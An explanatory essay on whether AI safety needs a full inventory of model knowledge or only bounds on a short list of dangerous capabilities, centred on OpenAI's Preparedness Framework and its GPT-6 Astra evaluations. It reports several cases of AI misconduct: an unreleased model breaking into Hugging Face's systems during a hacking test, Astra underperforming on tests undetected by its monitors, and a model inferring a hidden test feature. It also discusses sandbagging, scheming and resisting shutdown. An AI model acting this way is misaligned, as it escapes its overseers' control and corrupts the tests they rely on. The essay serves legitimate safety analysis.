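# Whether AI safety requires a knowledge inventory or only bounds on dangerous capabilities

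## What the dispute is about

AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through malfunction or deliberate misuse. Much of the field now works on general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots and coding agents, which can write software, answer expert questions in chemistry or law and carry out long tasks on a computer. Nobody, including the companies that make them, has a complete account of what these models know. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Some argue that nobody can vouch for a model without a catalogue of what it knows. The usual reply is that a catalogue is unnecessary, because it is enough to show that the model cannot do grave damage in a few areas, such as biological weapons and cyberattack. Critics of this reply object that any such list will omit dangers nobody foresaw.

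### Abilities that nobody specified

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gives the example that a food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function into it. Nobody writes the functions of a general-purpose model this way. The model is a network of simple processing units, and the strength of each connection between them is a number called a weight. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with more than 100 expert contributors, describes how developers set the weights. First they run billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound through the network, while an algorithm adjusts the weights to correct the network's mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Then they refine the result on narrower data,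 or reward the outputs they want. Skills such as translation or chemistry develop during this process. Amodei borrows his colleague Chris Olah's description of such systems as "grown more than they are built".

Developers find out what a model can do by trying it, and Barnett and Thiergart's *Declare and Justify* (2024) adds that sometimes even this doesn't tell them. It quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI, who called predicting a model's abilities before training "a fun guessing game". *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) recalls that users of OpenAI's GPT-3 discovered it could reason through a problem in written steps, which its developers hadn't known, and adds that no known test or analysis can rule out such surprises. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) reports that users of an image model got markedly better pictures when they added "generated by Unreal Engine", a reference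 to video-game software, to their requests.

### Four kinds of ignorance

"We don't know what is in these models" can mean at least four things, and a developer may know little about one and a lot about another. Arguments for catastrophic risk also differ in which of these meanings they depend on.

The plainest kind of ignorance is about **items**, the facts and concepts the model holds. Here, a model "knows" something if it will produce or use the information under some suitable prompt. A *knowledge inventory* would be a complete, item-by-item account of what a model knows and can do. Researchers have made a start on the factual part. Asking the model directly does not work. When Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025, *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*) asked ChatGPT how many individual people it knew, it gave an evasive answer. The database they were auditing, GPTKB v1.5,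 contains about 1.2 million people. Its builders prompted OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for short statements about one starting subject, then about each new name in the answers, and so on. This produced 100 million statements about 6.1 million things for a little over $14,000, and about 75% of the statements were true. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) describes a successor that takes more care to separate different things with the same name. It is smaller, with 38.4 million statements about 1.6 million things, and 94.5% of a hand-checked sample of 200 statements were true.

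These lists are impressive but still far from an inventory. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024), which introduced the method, acknowledges that better prompts might draw out more, so any total is a minimum. It is also unclear what counts as an item. Ghosh and colleagues took 100 marriages that the database recorded in only one direction and prompted GPT-4.1 for the reverse statement. It gave the right spouse 9% of the time, which leaves open whether the other 91 marriages count as part of the model's knowledge. The contents are also lopsided from a safety point of view. In a sample of 1,000 entries, about 84% fell under the humanities and the arts, and 0.2% under science. Looking inside the network instead of prompting it has so far produced another partial count. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million "features", patterns of activity that correspond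 to recognisable concepts, in one medium-sized model, and believes that even a small model may contain a billion or more.

Another kind of ignorance concerns **abilities**, meaning what the model can do with the items it holds. A model can have the knowledge a task requires and still be unable to do the task. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025) describes a way to list abilities, in which one model invents tasks and sets them for another. The method found thousands of abilities, from elementary arithmetic to complex puzzles. But tests can overstate or understate what a model can do in the world. Bengio and colleagues note that test results often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice. In the GPT-3 case, by contrast, the developers missed an ability that the model had all along.

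A developer may also be ignorant of **hazards**, meaning which abilities could lead to serious harm. Studying the model alone can't settle this, because the answer depends on the world the model enters. Analysts therefore use a *threat model*, which describes a path from an ability to a specific serious harm and names who acts and what they lack. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) takes an example from the writer Holden Karnofsky. Hardly anyone both knows how to make a biological weapon and wants to use one, but a model that can act as the expert gives a would-be terrorist the missing know-how. If there were no such person, or if know-how were not what they lacked, the same skill in microbiology would only help students.

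Finally, a model's **propensity** is what it tends to do, as distinct from what it is able to do. A model with the skill to break into a computer network may refuse to, or may do so only in situations that no tester thought to stage. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) therefore separates tests for dangerous capabilities from tests of alignment, which check roughly whether the model will behave as it should across many settings. Tests of alignment are less developed. Barnett and Thiergart hold in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) that the field lacks even a theoretical approach to measuring propensities. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which adds to the difficulty.

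### Three positions

The case for an inventory starts from the fact that a model's harmful abilities draw on what it has learned. A tester who does not know what the model has learned has to guess where to look, and may find nothing harmful only because the guess was poor. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* comes close to this argument when it says that knowing a model's capabilities makes it easier to make the model safe, and it urges large research groups to scan models for abilities nobody has yet observed. Amodei hopes that tools for looking inside models will make it possible to "characterize what dangerous knowledge the models have". *Epistemic Twins* (2026), by researchers behind the GPTKB databases, argues that existing methods find only what the experimenter already thought to look for, and proposes setting out a model's factual knowledge comprehensively so that auditors can search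 it.

None of these works makes a complete inventory a condition of safety. Amodei wants an inventory of the dangerous part, and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* calls for more scanning. Writers more often claim that "nobody knows what these things contain" than demand an inventory, and readers infer the demand. Refuting the demand therefore refutes few people and does not address the claim about ignorance.

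Under the short-list reply, safety requires much less: a *capability bound* for each danger on the list. This is a justified claim that the model's ability at some harmful task lies below a stated level. Developers seek such bounds through *dangerous-capability evaluations*, which test whether a model can do tasks that stand in for a step towards serious harm. Barnett and Thiergart's *Declare and Justify* describes the process, in which evaluators work out how the system could cause harm, design stand-in tasks, try hard to get the model to do them, and act if it can. The effort to draw out a model's best performance, by prompting, tools or further training, is called *elicitation*. The relevant level is a *capability threshold*, the point at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards.

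If the model stays below every threshold, the developer can argue that the system is safe because it cannot cause the harm even if someone tries. This *inability argument* can be the core of a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) compares making a safety case to showing that a robber will not steal a diamond. One way to show this is to point out that the robber is an infant, which doesn't require knowing what the infant is thinking.

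The strongest version of the reply makes only modest claims about its tests. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating a result as a lower bound on what the model can do and leaving a conservative margin above it. A success proves the ability, but a failure may reflect poor elicitation, and how far tests can support an upper limit is a separate dispute. The reply's defenders also do not expect it to hold forever. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early safety cases will rely on inability and that later ones will need other arguments, once models cross the thresholds. That shift has started, with Bengio and colleagues reporting that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

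The objection is compatible with all of this. Even if every test on the list is perfect, there may be an *unlisted hazard*, a way of causing serious harm that no threat model in use describes and that the tests will therefore not find. To conclude that a system below every threshold is safe, a developer must also make the *completeness assumption* that the threat models in use cover all the serious ways to cause harm, or nearly all the risk. Barnett and Thiergart doubt this assumption, both for human attackers and for AI systems acting on their own. They give the example of a language model also trained on genetic data, which might identify biological threats that human experts miss. They think the assumption is more defensible for misuse, where evaluators only have to out-think the attackers, than for autonomous systems, which may find ways to cause harm that no human would.

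Defenders of testing concede part of this. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* recommends that tests cover "as many plausible extreme risk threat models as possible", a sensible aim that stops short of covering all of them. It also acknowledges that anticipating every pathway is difficult. Carpenter and colleagues reply that it is impossible.

Current practice gives the objection some support. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) sorted safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, by the kind of risk they address. It counted 33 that deal with behaviour people anticipate but do not yet understand, and two that deal with the entirely unforeseen. The low second figure is not alarming, because a fixed set of questions is poorly suited to finding what its writers did not imagine. *Open-ended red teaming*, which is adversarial testing for hazards not named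 in advance, is better suited to this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's safety policy 0% on open-ended red teaming because the policy contained no procedure for finding new kinds of risk before release.

### Why an inventory is neither necessary nor enough

Putting a bound on a dangerous capability does not require an inventory of what the model knows. If a harmful task requires some step, and the model fails at that step however hard skilled people try to help it, then the model cannot do the task, whatever facts it knows. Similarly, nobody needs to know what a person has read about tides to be confident that someone who cannot swim one length of a pool will not swim the English Channel. The argument for a bound can fail if the step is not really required or if the people did not try hard enough, but a list of the model's facts would not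 fix either problem.

An inventory of single facts would also not be enough, because harm can come from combining items that are harmless on their own. The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of items. A million facts form 1,000,000 × 999,999 / 2 pairs, or about 5 × 10^11. A reviewer who checked one pair every second without stopping would need almost 16,000 years. The 100 million statements of GPTKB v1.5 form about 5 × 10^15 pairs, and many useful plans need more than two facts. Nearly all of these pairs are worthless, such as a footballer's birthplace and the boiling point of a solvent, but a list of single facts doesn't show which few matter. If an inventory had to include every combination and everything the model can do with it, it would be complete by definition but too long for anyone to write or read.

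Even with unlimited time to read an inventory, a reader could miss a dangerous entry, because entries are not labelled as dangerous. Recognising one requires a threat model, which is some idea of who might use the knowledge and for what. An inventory could therefore contain a hazard that nobody recognises because nobody has imagined it. A short list of dangerous capabilities has the same limit, but the longer inventory has a real advantage, because an expert browsing it may find an entry that suggests a new threat model. This is a good reason to build partial inventories, but it does not make a complete inventory a test of safety.

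### The dispute as a sum

If the inventory drops out as a requirement, what remains is a disagreement between the short-list reply and the objection to it, and simple arithmetic shows where it lies. Take risk to mean the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity, added up over all the ways the harm could come about, and count each way once. Then

total risk = risk from listed hazards + risk from unlisted hazards

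The reply is about the first term and the objection is about the second. Both can be right, because a developer may reduce the first term to almost zero without changing the second.

Suppose, for illustration, that listed hazards carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, and that testing and safeguards cut it to 1 in 10,000. If unlisted hazards add 1 in 100,000, the total risk falls by almost nine tenths. If they add 1 in 500, the same effort lowers it by less than a third. The completeness assumption is that the real world resembles the first case, so it allows for some risk from unlisted hazards.

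Carpenter and colleagues use a similar sum with three terms, for catastrophes that have already happened, those that somebody has imagined, and those that nobody has. The division between listed and unlisted hazards is slightly different, because developers list only some of what has happened or been imagined. For example, one policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* includes measurability among its criteria for a capability, so a danger that specialists know well can stay off the list because nobody has a test for it. The unlisted hazards therefore include some that a developer could add now and others that nobody can yet name.

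## How developers choose and test a short list of dangers

Several large AI companies have written policies based on a short list of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the easiest to follow from start to finish, because OpenAI publishes detailed results when it applies the framework to a major model.

Version 2 of the framework dates from April 2025. In August 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it "will evolve" the framework and needs a broader approach. It did so because an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking skill, and because a forthcoming model, Astra, looked as if it might cross the framework's highest threshold for cyberattack. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after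 the Hugging Face breach*, calls the change a rewrite. OpenAI still applied the version 2 thresholds when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

### Choosing the domains

OpenAI bases the framework on its belief that only "a limited number of AI capabilities" could pose new risks of severe harm. Harm counts as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI handles lesser harms through other policies.

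OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria. The risk must be plausible, meaning that someone can trace a causal path from the capability to severe harm. It must be measurable, meaning that OpenAI can build or borrow evaluations that closely follow the potential for that harm. It must be severe, with a believable threat model that ends in harm large enough to meet the definition. It must be net new, which rules out anything the same kind of attacker could already do at the same scale and cost with the tools of 2021. And it must be instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that people feel the harm at once or no feasible remedy exists.

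These criteria exclude many harms. A model that made ordinary fraud slightly cheaper would fail the novelty criterion and probably the severity criterion. A slow harm, such as a profession gradually losing its skills, would fail the last criterion as long as people could notice the loss and reverse it.

Three areas meet OpenAI's criteria, and the company calls them Tracked Categories. They are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is a system's ability to speed up AI research, including research on itself. Version 1 also tracked persuasion, which OpenAI dropped because, it said, persuasion did not fit the definition of severe harm. The company chooses the categories through what it calls a holistic risk assessment, based on its own research and advice from academics, industry bodies and the US government. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal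 committee of OpenAI leaders, approves the threat model for each category.

### From a threat model to a threshold

In biology, the threat model for the lower of OpenAI's two thresholds concerns non-state terrorists who use known biological or chemical agents. The attacker is a "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, hypothesizes that one of the main bottlenecks for novices is laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people pick up at the bench and seldom write down.

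The threshold follows from this description. A model reaches "High" if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat, beyond the help that unlimited access to the tools of 2021 would give. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing the model.

A model reaches the second threshold, "Critical", if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to the agents that US public health authorities put in their most dangerous class. It also reaches this threshold if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can engineer a biological threat from start to finish with no human involved. At this level OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, and commits to halting further development until it has specified what those safeguards must be.

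Both thresholds describe effects on the world, and "meaningful" help has no natural unit. The only direct test of the High threshold would be to give novices a model and see whether they could make a weapon, so evaluators need something they can measure safely instead.

### Building the stand-in tasks

To test models against the High threshold, OpenAI used four sets of questions about laboratory work that has gone wrong. The first has 322 questions written by virologists. Each describes an experiment, sometimes with a photograph, and the model must select every true statement and no false ones. The second uses 108 published laboratory procedures, each with a serious mistake inserted, and the model must explain how to fix it. The third has 60 multiple-choice questions whose answers are supposedly known only to people who have done the work or know someone who has. The fourth has 156 questions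 about 52 procedures that scientists wrote down from their own practice, so the model cannot have found them online.

OpenAI fixed an "indicative threshold" for each set in advance, a score suggesting that the model may have crossed the real threshold. For three sets, this score is roughly that of an expert at the 80th percentile. For the multiple-choice set, it is the score obtained by giving the experts' most common answer to each question.

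| Question set | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column matters because Astra learned in training to refuse some requests that could help an attacker. A refusal shows the model's propensity, but not whether it could have answered, so OpenAI counts every refusal as a correct answer. This changed the result on the tacit-knowledge set, where the two scores differ by 16 of the 60 questions. Astra passes two of the four thresholds without the adjustment and three with it.

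For the Critical threshold, the bottlenecks OpenAI considers include inventing and designing a new pathogen. In the tests, the model predicts the results of experiments, mostly from unpublished data. One test has the model rank variants of a virus used in gene therapy by how well their outer shells will assemble. Astra scored 0.528, below the indicative threshold of 0.600, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. In another, it predicted how single changes to a human protein would alter the protein's function, and scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. It also scored below the thresholds on the other two tests, which concerned how coronaviruses enter cells and how a virus that infects bacteria evolves. OpenAI says it was difficult to set thresholds for the three newest tests, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

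None of these tasks is itself dangerous, but they test skills that making a weapon may require. For the protein test, OpenAI reasons that predicting the effect of a given change is a more constrained task than designing something new, so a model that predicts poorly probably cannot design. Failing a test that is easier than the real step is therefore evidence that a model cannot do that step, provided the step depends on the skill being tested. Passing is only weak evidence of danger, because a model can answer questions about failed experiments better than most virologists and still not get a beginner through months of laboratory work.

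### Drawing out the model's best performance

Each score also depends on how hard the evaluators tried. OpenAI aims to approximate what the attacker in the threat model could get out of the system. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, using the most powerful settings and the best available scaffolds, the surrounding software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps. If the company plans to release a model's weights, the evaluators should also train it further on the dangerous task, since an attacker could do so.

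To meet the requirement about refusals, OpenAI counted Astra's refusals as correct on the four High tests. For Critical, it reported results from a "helpful-only" version trained without the usual refusals. The first method is more cautious, because the model would presumably have got some of the refused questions wrong. OpenAI still treats the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what users might achieve.

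### Making the decision

The scores go into a report to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a deeper investigation, such as a laboratory study. The group then makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects, and a board committee oversees the process. Outside evaluators take part when OpenAI decides that a model warrants it and suitable ones are available.

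As a precaution, OpenAI treated Astra as having reached the High level in biology. It acknowledged that two of the three tests Astra passed may have become too easy to be informative, and that further laboratory studies might reverse the finding. Astra scored below the threshold on all four tests for the Critical level, so OpenAI did not treat it as Critical.

OpenAI classes a model as Critical for cyberattack if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems from a broad instruction. In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, OpenAI reported that scores on a set of hacking exercises had risen from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November, and that it was planning as though each new model could reach High. On August 7, 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier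 of critical cyber capabilities*, it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes further testing. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. The evaluators worried that it had seen those flaws in training, so they built a new test from 20 serious, more recently published flaws in a browser component. While working on these, Astra found and used two unreported flaws. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser and operating system, and it built an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. On September 1, OpenAI classed the model as Critical.

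Tests of browser attacks provide much more direct evidence than the biology tests, because evaluators can let a model attack a real browser on a machine they own and see whether the attack works. Nobody can responsibly run the equivalent experiment with a pathogen, so a decision about biology depends far more on whether the threat model and the stand-in tasks are right.

The Astra case also shows how much discretion the procedure leaves to OpenAI. Version 2 calls for the company to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in and held back its largest planned run until August 28, but it continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. Whether this satisfied the rule depends on whether the rule applied from August 7, when OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level, or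 only from September 1, when it confirmed it. It was up to OpenAI to decide, and the company had a commercial interest in the answer. An early review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had found version 2 clearer than its predecessor but complained that it "isn't much of a commitment" because it didn't specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work.

### How the lists compare

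OpenAI has a second list in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. The document explains how the company meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code sets out how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach, with the newer document applying parts of it to legal duties.

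The second list is longer, with four categories: cyber offence, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), harmful manipulation, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It also has a lower threshold, covering risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. That dollar figure is less than a hundredth of the Preparedness Framework's.

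Most of these differences come from the rules. The EU code names the same four categories but also obliges developers to look for other large-scale risks, including risks to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if the model gives expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

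Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in February 2026, sets thresholds for help with known and with novel chemical or biological weapons, for models in a position to carry out high-stakes sabotage, and for automated research. It has no formal threshold for cyberattacks. The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and automated AI research, and takes an exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control.

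| List | Weapons | Cyberattack | Loss of control and AI-led research | Manipulation | Search for other risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical; nuclear under research | Yes | Self-improvement; the rest under research | No | At the company's discretion |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | All four kinds | Yes | Yes, partly exploratory | Yes, exploratory | General process for identifying risks |
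| Anthropic, version 3.0 | Biological and chemical | No formal threshold | Sabotage and automated research | No | At the company's discretion |
| Google DeepMind, version 3 | All four kinds | Yes | Automated research; the rest exploratory | Yes | At the company's discretion |
| EU code | All four kinds | Yes | Yes | Yes | Required |
| SB 53 | All four kinds | If without meaningful human oversight | Yes | No | Not required |

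Every list includes biological weapons and some form of AI systems escaping human control. The developers did not work independently, however. OpenAI notes that Meta's framework informed its five criteria and that its reporting practice parallels Anthropic's. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is designed to follow the law. The agreement is some evidence that the shared items belong on a list, but much weaker evidence that the lists are complete.

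The lists also differ. Anthropic's policy sets no formal threshold for cyberattack, the one domain in which OpenAI has classed a model as Critical. Manipulation appears on three of the six lists, including OpenAI's, but OpenAI expects monitoring after release to do more good than testing beforehand.

Only the EU code requires developers to search for further risks. The first version of OpenAI's framework (OpenAI, 2023) went further than the current one by including a process for identifying categories of catastrophic risk that nobody had yet recognised. Version 2 relies instead on the holistic assessment, and OpenAI described the revision in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most".

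### The case that a short list is enough

The argument for a short list begins with the difficulty of causing mass harm. Almost no one who might want to kill thousands of people is able to, and a small group could do it only with something that greatly multiplies its efforts, such as a pathogen that spreads or software that attacks many systems at once. Few such things exist, and specialists have studied the known ones for decades.

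Each route also has bottlenecks. Basic information about nuclear weapons design is public, as OpenAI points out, but a working weapon also takes classified expertise, fissile material and specialised equipment. A model trained on every physics textbook still couldn't supply the uranium. For biological threats, OpenAI's tests follow five stages: conceiving the attack, acquiring the agent, producing more of it, preparing it for use, and releasing it. An attacker has to complete all five, so the overall chance of success can't be higher than the chance at the hardest stage. If a novice with a model's help has a 1 in 100 chance of producing more of the agent, the whole plan's chance is at most 1 in 100, however much the model helps with the other four stages.

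Developers build a threat model by starting from the harm and working backwards to the steps it requires, which avoids the problem of combinations that makes an inventory unworkable. The severity criterion then rules out most subjects before any testing, since almost none of a model's knowledge of literature, sport or cookery could lead to a thousand deaths. The requirement that a risk be new rules out much of what remains.

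Effort is also limited. To set the thresholds for three of the four High tests in biology, the evaluators needed answers from 36 virologists, 19 scientists with laboratory experience and another 12 with doctorates. Tests can also stop being useful. OpenAI is considering retiring two of those four, and has already retired two of its three earlier tests for Critical, one of them partly because some versions of the model had inferred a hidden feature of the test from a variable's name. Safeguards cost money as well, and OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. A company that tried to test and safeguard a hundred domains this thoroughly would probably do all of them badly.

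A list is also easy to check. Outsiders can compare a company's conduct with a published threshold, as with the dates in the Astra case, and can see when the company removes an item. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, could object to the removal of persuasion in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* because both versions were public. A promise to prevent all serious harm would be much harder for critics to check.

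These are good reasons to have a short list, but limited effort and ease of checking would favour one even if it missed a good deal. Only the claim that mass harm has few routes, all of them known, supports the assumption that the list is complete. That claim is plausible for attacks by people using familiar weapons, where there is a long record of attempts and failures to study. It is harder to defend for AI self-improvement, where OpenAI itself expects consequences that are hard to predict. Even in biology, the bottlenecks are partly conjecture, since OpenAI says only that it "hypothesizes" what they are.

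### Dangers that nobody can measure yet

Unlike the other four criteria, measurability depends on the state of testing rather than on how dangerous something is. It is meant to keep hazards that can't be measured off the tracked list, because a threshold is of little use if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it.

OpenAI has a second tier of five Research Categories, for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not meet all the criteria for the first. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. Autonomous replication and adaptation is the ability to survive, spread and gather resources while resisting shutdown. Sandbagging means performing differently on a safety test than in real use, for instance by hiding an ability. Undermining safeguards covers deception and sabotage of the measures meant to contain a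 model. The fifth category is nuclear and radiological weapons.

The criterion can leave a severe danger untracked, as it does with nuclear weapons. OpenAI expects these to pose much more severe risks than radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, and it gives priority to research on nuclear risks. But it does not track those risks, because the relevant knowledge is classified and the company cannot fully study weapons development without it. The physical barriers to building a bomb make this less alarming than it sounds, but restricted access to the evidence means that a weapon that could kill many thousands of people gets less regular testing than some other dangers.

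For a Research Category, OpenAI promises to develop the threat model, work on ways to measure the ability, and share summaries of what it learns where it can. It also sets out possible responses. For example, because of concern about long-range autonomy, OpenAI requires a report on its safeguards against a model acting on its own if that model is High or Critical in a tracked area. Research Categories have no thresholds of their own that would delay a release.

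That gap is serious for sandbagging, since a model that hides its abilities could pass every test in the tracked categories. When evaluators pushed Astra to evade its monitors, OpenAI found that it could underperform on tests without the monitors noticing. This result concerns what Astra can do when pushed, and OpenAI's other tests suggested that it breaks safety rules less often than its predecessor. Still, a bound on a tracked ability is reliable only if the model performed as well as it could on the tests.

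Mowshowitz's broader complaint is that the framework deals only with dangers that are specific, named and measurable. The five Research Categories partly address his objection about measurement, but not the one about names, because each is a danger that somebody at OpenAI had already thought of.

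## Whether a listed ability can be shown or made absent

The short-list reply should be strongest inside the domains it lists, where a developer knows what to look for. The developer can bound a listed ability either by testing a finished model and arguing from its failures that it lacks the ability, or by training the model so that it never learns the relevant material.

### What a failed test shows

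Passing a test proves that a model has the ability, but failing may only reflect poor elicitation. Nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation has drawn out a model's best performance. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can set a lower bound on an ability but not an upper one.

Their evidence includes a test called CyberSecEval 2, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, flaws that let a program write past the memory set aside for it. Project Naptime then gave the same model a better scaffold, and the model exploited 71% of the flaws with a single attempt at each and all of them when allowed several attempts. Anyone who had taken 5% as the model's upper limit would have been wrong by a factor of at least 14.

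Models can also learn from their prompts. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task may look safe but could still reach the required level after learning the missing skill this way. A developer who treats failed tests as evidence of safety therefore needs the model to fail by a wide margin.

How thorough elicitation must be depends on who would use the ability. For misuse, evaluators only have to get more out of the model than attackers will. Barnett and Thiergart think a developer may be able to justify assuming this if evaluators can fine-tune a version without safety training while the public gets only monitored access. Evaluators lose that advantage if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them, and they may not match a state's resources anyway. For a model acting on its own, evaluators would have to get close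 to the limit of what it can do, and Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to justify claiming that they have. Models may also recognise a test or deliberately underperform on it, which makes a low score even weaker evidence that the ability is absent.

A bound on misuse is a claim about what people with certain tools could get from a model, and it can go out of date when better tools appear.

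### Stand-in tasks that are easier than the harm

Defenders of testing can accept all this and still argue that a model's failure is informative when the stand-in task is an easier version of a step that the harm requires. The difference in difficulty allows for imperfect elicitation, because an attacker would have to get the model to do the easier task, which the evaluators could not, and then the harder one.

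The argument depends on what Barnett and Thiergart call proxy-task validity, which means that success at the proxy task must be necessary for success at the real task. If the real task can be done without it, the argument fails. They think evaluators could justify this assumption for misuse if the evaluators understand the possible attacks as well as the attackers do.

For one of OpenAI's tests of Astra for the Critical level in biology, an academic collaborator supplied unpublished measurements of how three newly studied bat coronaviruses interact with the receptor protein they use to enter cells, in versions taken from 35 mammals. Astra had to predict measurements that OpenAI held back, and it could not have memorised them because they were unpublished. The test covers only existing viral proteins, whereas designing a pathogen would require inventing new ones. Astra scored 0.42 against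 an indicative threshold of 0.75. A version trained without the usual refusals scored 0.45, so refusals do not explain the low result.

This is decent evidence that Astra could not design such a virus by prediction alone. It is less certain that prediction is necessary. OpenAI notes that such predictions help researchers decide which experiments to run first, which implies that a well-equipped laboratory could do without them by running more experiments. The bound is therefore more reliable for an attacker with few resources than for a state weapons programme.

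For models acting on their own, Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro is the most explicit attempt to show that an ability is absent. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) explains that, to cause severe harm while covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend, a model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances. Stand-in tests suggest that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. The external reviewers praised the clarity of the argument, which avoids the harder problem of proving that the model's goals are what its developers intended.

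Since the model needs both abilities, the absence of either would be enough, which seems to give the developer a second chance to be right. That second chance helps less if the two tests tend to fail together. Suppose each test has a 1 in 10 chance of missing an ability the model has. The chance that both miss is 1 in 100 if their errors are independent, but could be as high as 1 in 10 if one flaw in the method causes both. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which builds on DeepMind's case, lists the shared testing method among its objections. It also objects that a comparison with human stealth may understate the risk, because an AI system may use strategies no human would. Another of its objections is that tools, memory and scaffolding might add stealth the tested model did not have. The objection about inhuman strategies challenges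 the claim that the step is necessary, and better elicitation would not answer it.

### How much a run of failures rules out

Many abilities show up only some of the time. A model might fail at a task on most attempts and succeed on a few, and evaluators who see no successes need to know how rare success could still be. Let *p* be the chance of success on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a run that bad would happen only 5% of the time:

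(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*.

After 300 attempts without a success, the true rate could still be 1%, which would produce 10,000 successes in a million attempts. Evaluators would need about 3 million failures in a row to bring the upper bound on the rate down to one in a million.

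Whether a 1% success rate is dangerous depends on whether the attacker can recognise a success. Someone attacking software can have the model try thousands of times and check automatically which attempt worked, so a 1% rate is almost as useful as a 100% rate. A novice with a hundred different sets of laboratory instructions, only one of them correct, may have no way to find it except by spending weeks on each, so an upper bound of 1% is fairly reassuring for biology even though it is alarming for cyberattack.

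The calculation also assumes that the test attempts are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of one question provide much less evidence than 300 independent attempts, and attackers will look for the prompts that work.

Counting successes ignores how close each failure came to succeeding. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this information to predict what will happen at a larger scale. They first estimate the "elicitation probability" of each query in a small test set, which is the probability that the model's answer will contain the harmful content. A query that the model refuses 999 times out of 1,000 has an elicitation probability of 0.001, although the model would almost certainly refuse it on a single try.

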